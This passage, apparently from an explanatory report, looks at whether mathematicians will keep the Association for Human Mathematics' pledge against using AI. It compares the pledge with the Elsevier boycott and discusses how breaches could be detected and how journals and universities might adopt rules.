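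Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016), in *On the Cost of Knowledge*, checked whether signatories had kept their promise not to publish with Elsevier by looking up the later papers of about 500 in chemistry and 500 in psychology. They couldn't identify 21% of the people, and another 19% seemed to have published nothing since signing. 23% had published with Elsevier, and 37% had published only elsewhere. Among those who had published, 38% had therefore broken the promise.

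The figure could be too high or too low. Many of those who broke the promise were neither first nor last author and may not have chosen the journal. Others may not have realised that Elsevier owned it. But Heyman and colleagues couldn't count papers that Elsevier's journals had rejected, and they gave signatories the benefit of the doubt when dates were missing. The sample included no mathematicians, who started the boycott and may have cared about it more.

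The AHM's pledge differs from the Elsevier boycott in several ways that affect both its power and the temptation to break it.

| | Elsevier boycott | AHM pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Nearly 16,000 after four years, from all fields | 1,008 after less than six weeks, from mathematics |
| What the company needs | A constant supply of papers, referees and editors | A fairly small number of mathematicians |
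| What signatories can do instead | Publish in another company's journal | Write their own papers and, in the caucus, do research without AI |
| Who can see a breach | Anyone who looks up the paper | Often nobody, unless it involves a job or publicity |

Elsevier depended on its boycotters far more than AI companies depend on the AHM's members, yet the boycott changed less than its organisers had hoped. This is a bad sign for the AHM's power over companies. The Elsevier case is a less reliable guide to how many members will keep their word. Most mathematicians were never going to work for OpenAI, so keeping that promise takes them no effort. The promise about text takes more time, and keeping the caucus promise can mean losing a job, so members are more likely to break those two. If 38% of the caucus broke its promise, that would be about 250 people.

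Heyman and colleagues compared the boycott to a social dilemma. The job applicants Mira and Jonas face a similar one, but an applicant who secretly uses AI is harder to catch than an author who publishes with Elsevier.

### Detecting a broken promise

People would usually find out if a member took a job at an AI company or appeared in its advertising. Paid consulting is easier to hide, especially if the contract is confidential.

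Text is harder to check because software that tries to recognise AI-generated writing makes mistakes, and even a small error rate matters when most people are honest. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50 of the 1,008 members publish AI-generated text. A program that catches 80% of them finds 40. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 958, that adds 19 innocent people, about a third of everyone flagged. The AHM could hardly expel members on that basis, and it hasn't said it would.

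Using AI in research may leave no trace in the paper. The company that runs the chatbot may have a record of the conversation, but the association is very unlikely to ask OpenAI to check on its members. Co-authors are most likely to notice, and they would recognise a breach because members have to tell them about the pledge. Telling co-authors also addresses a weakness of the Elsevier boycott, where someone else might choose the journal. However, a co-author who benefits from the faster work has little reason to complain.

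A journal could make the AHM's pledge more credible by requiring every author to state how they used AI. It couldn't verify these statements, but a caucus member who had secretly used a model would have to lie in print to hide it, which is more serious than staying quiet. The Leiden group's main recommendation is that all authors make such statements.

### Changing the rules

A few dozen AHM members on editorial boards and hiring committees could have more influence than a thousand people who refuse privately. An editorial board can set conditions for everyone who submits a paper to its journal, including nonmembers, who make up about 98% of mathematicians. A hiring committee can do the same for applicants.

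The Association for Human Mathematics says its working groups will provide "policy proposals and tools". On 22 October, Actu Alt Plus still listed these proposals among the things to watch for. The association doesn't appear to have published any since, so journals and departments have nothing to adopt yet. This isn't surprising after less than three months; the Leiden group took eight months to draft its declaration.

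Some organisations have adopted rules that AHM members would like, but for other reasons. In 2025, a year before the AHM existed, the Association for Women in Mathematics required contributors to its newsletter to express their views "in their own words and voice" (AWM Newsletter, 2025). arXiv limited submissions because the number of papers was growing. Neither they nor the International Mathematical Union nor the German Mathematical Society has adopted the AHM's ban on AI-generated text for mathematics as a whole.

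Universities are mostly moving towards AI. On 7 October, Caltech (2026) announced a platform, built with the American Institute of Mathematics, to help people organise and carry out mathematical work "without losing track of the more human aspects". Mathematicians helped to design it, so it may give them more say than an AI company's product would. It will make them less dependent on AI companies only if it can run without those companies' models.

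The California State University system has a three-year, $39 million contract with OpenAI. In October, students at San Diego State University called on the system to cancel it (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*). The contract is worth almost eight times OpenAI's pledge to the mathematics foundation, and administrators can end or renew it without consulting mathematicians.

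The later history of the Elsevier dispute suggests that decisions like this matter more than individual promises. In 2015, the association of Dutch universities asked academics to resign as editors of Elsevier's journals, and soon afterwards the publisher agreed to gradually make articles by Dutch researchers free to read. The whole editorial board of the linguistics journal *Lingua* left that year and founded an open-access replacement, *Glossa*. In 2019, the University of California cancelled its Elsevier subscriptions. Heyman and colleagues had concluded that boycotts may need support from universities or funders to have a real impact.

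AHM members could copy the *Lingua* editors fairly easily, because mathematicians run their own journals. Copying the Dutch universities would be much harder. A mathematics department accounts for only a small part of what a university buys from AI companies, so its members would need allies in other departments, where many people use the same products for work unrelated to proofs.
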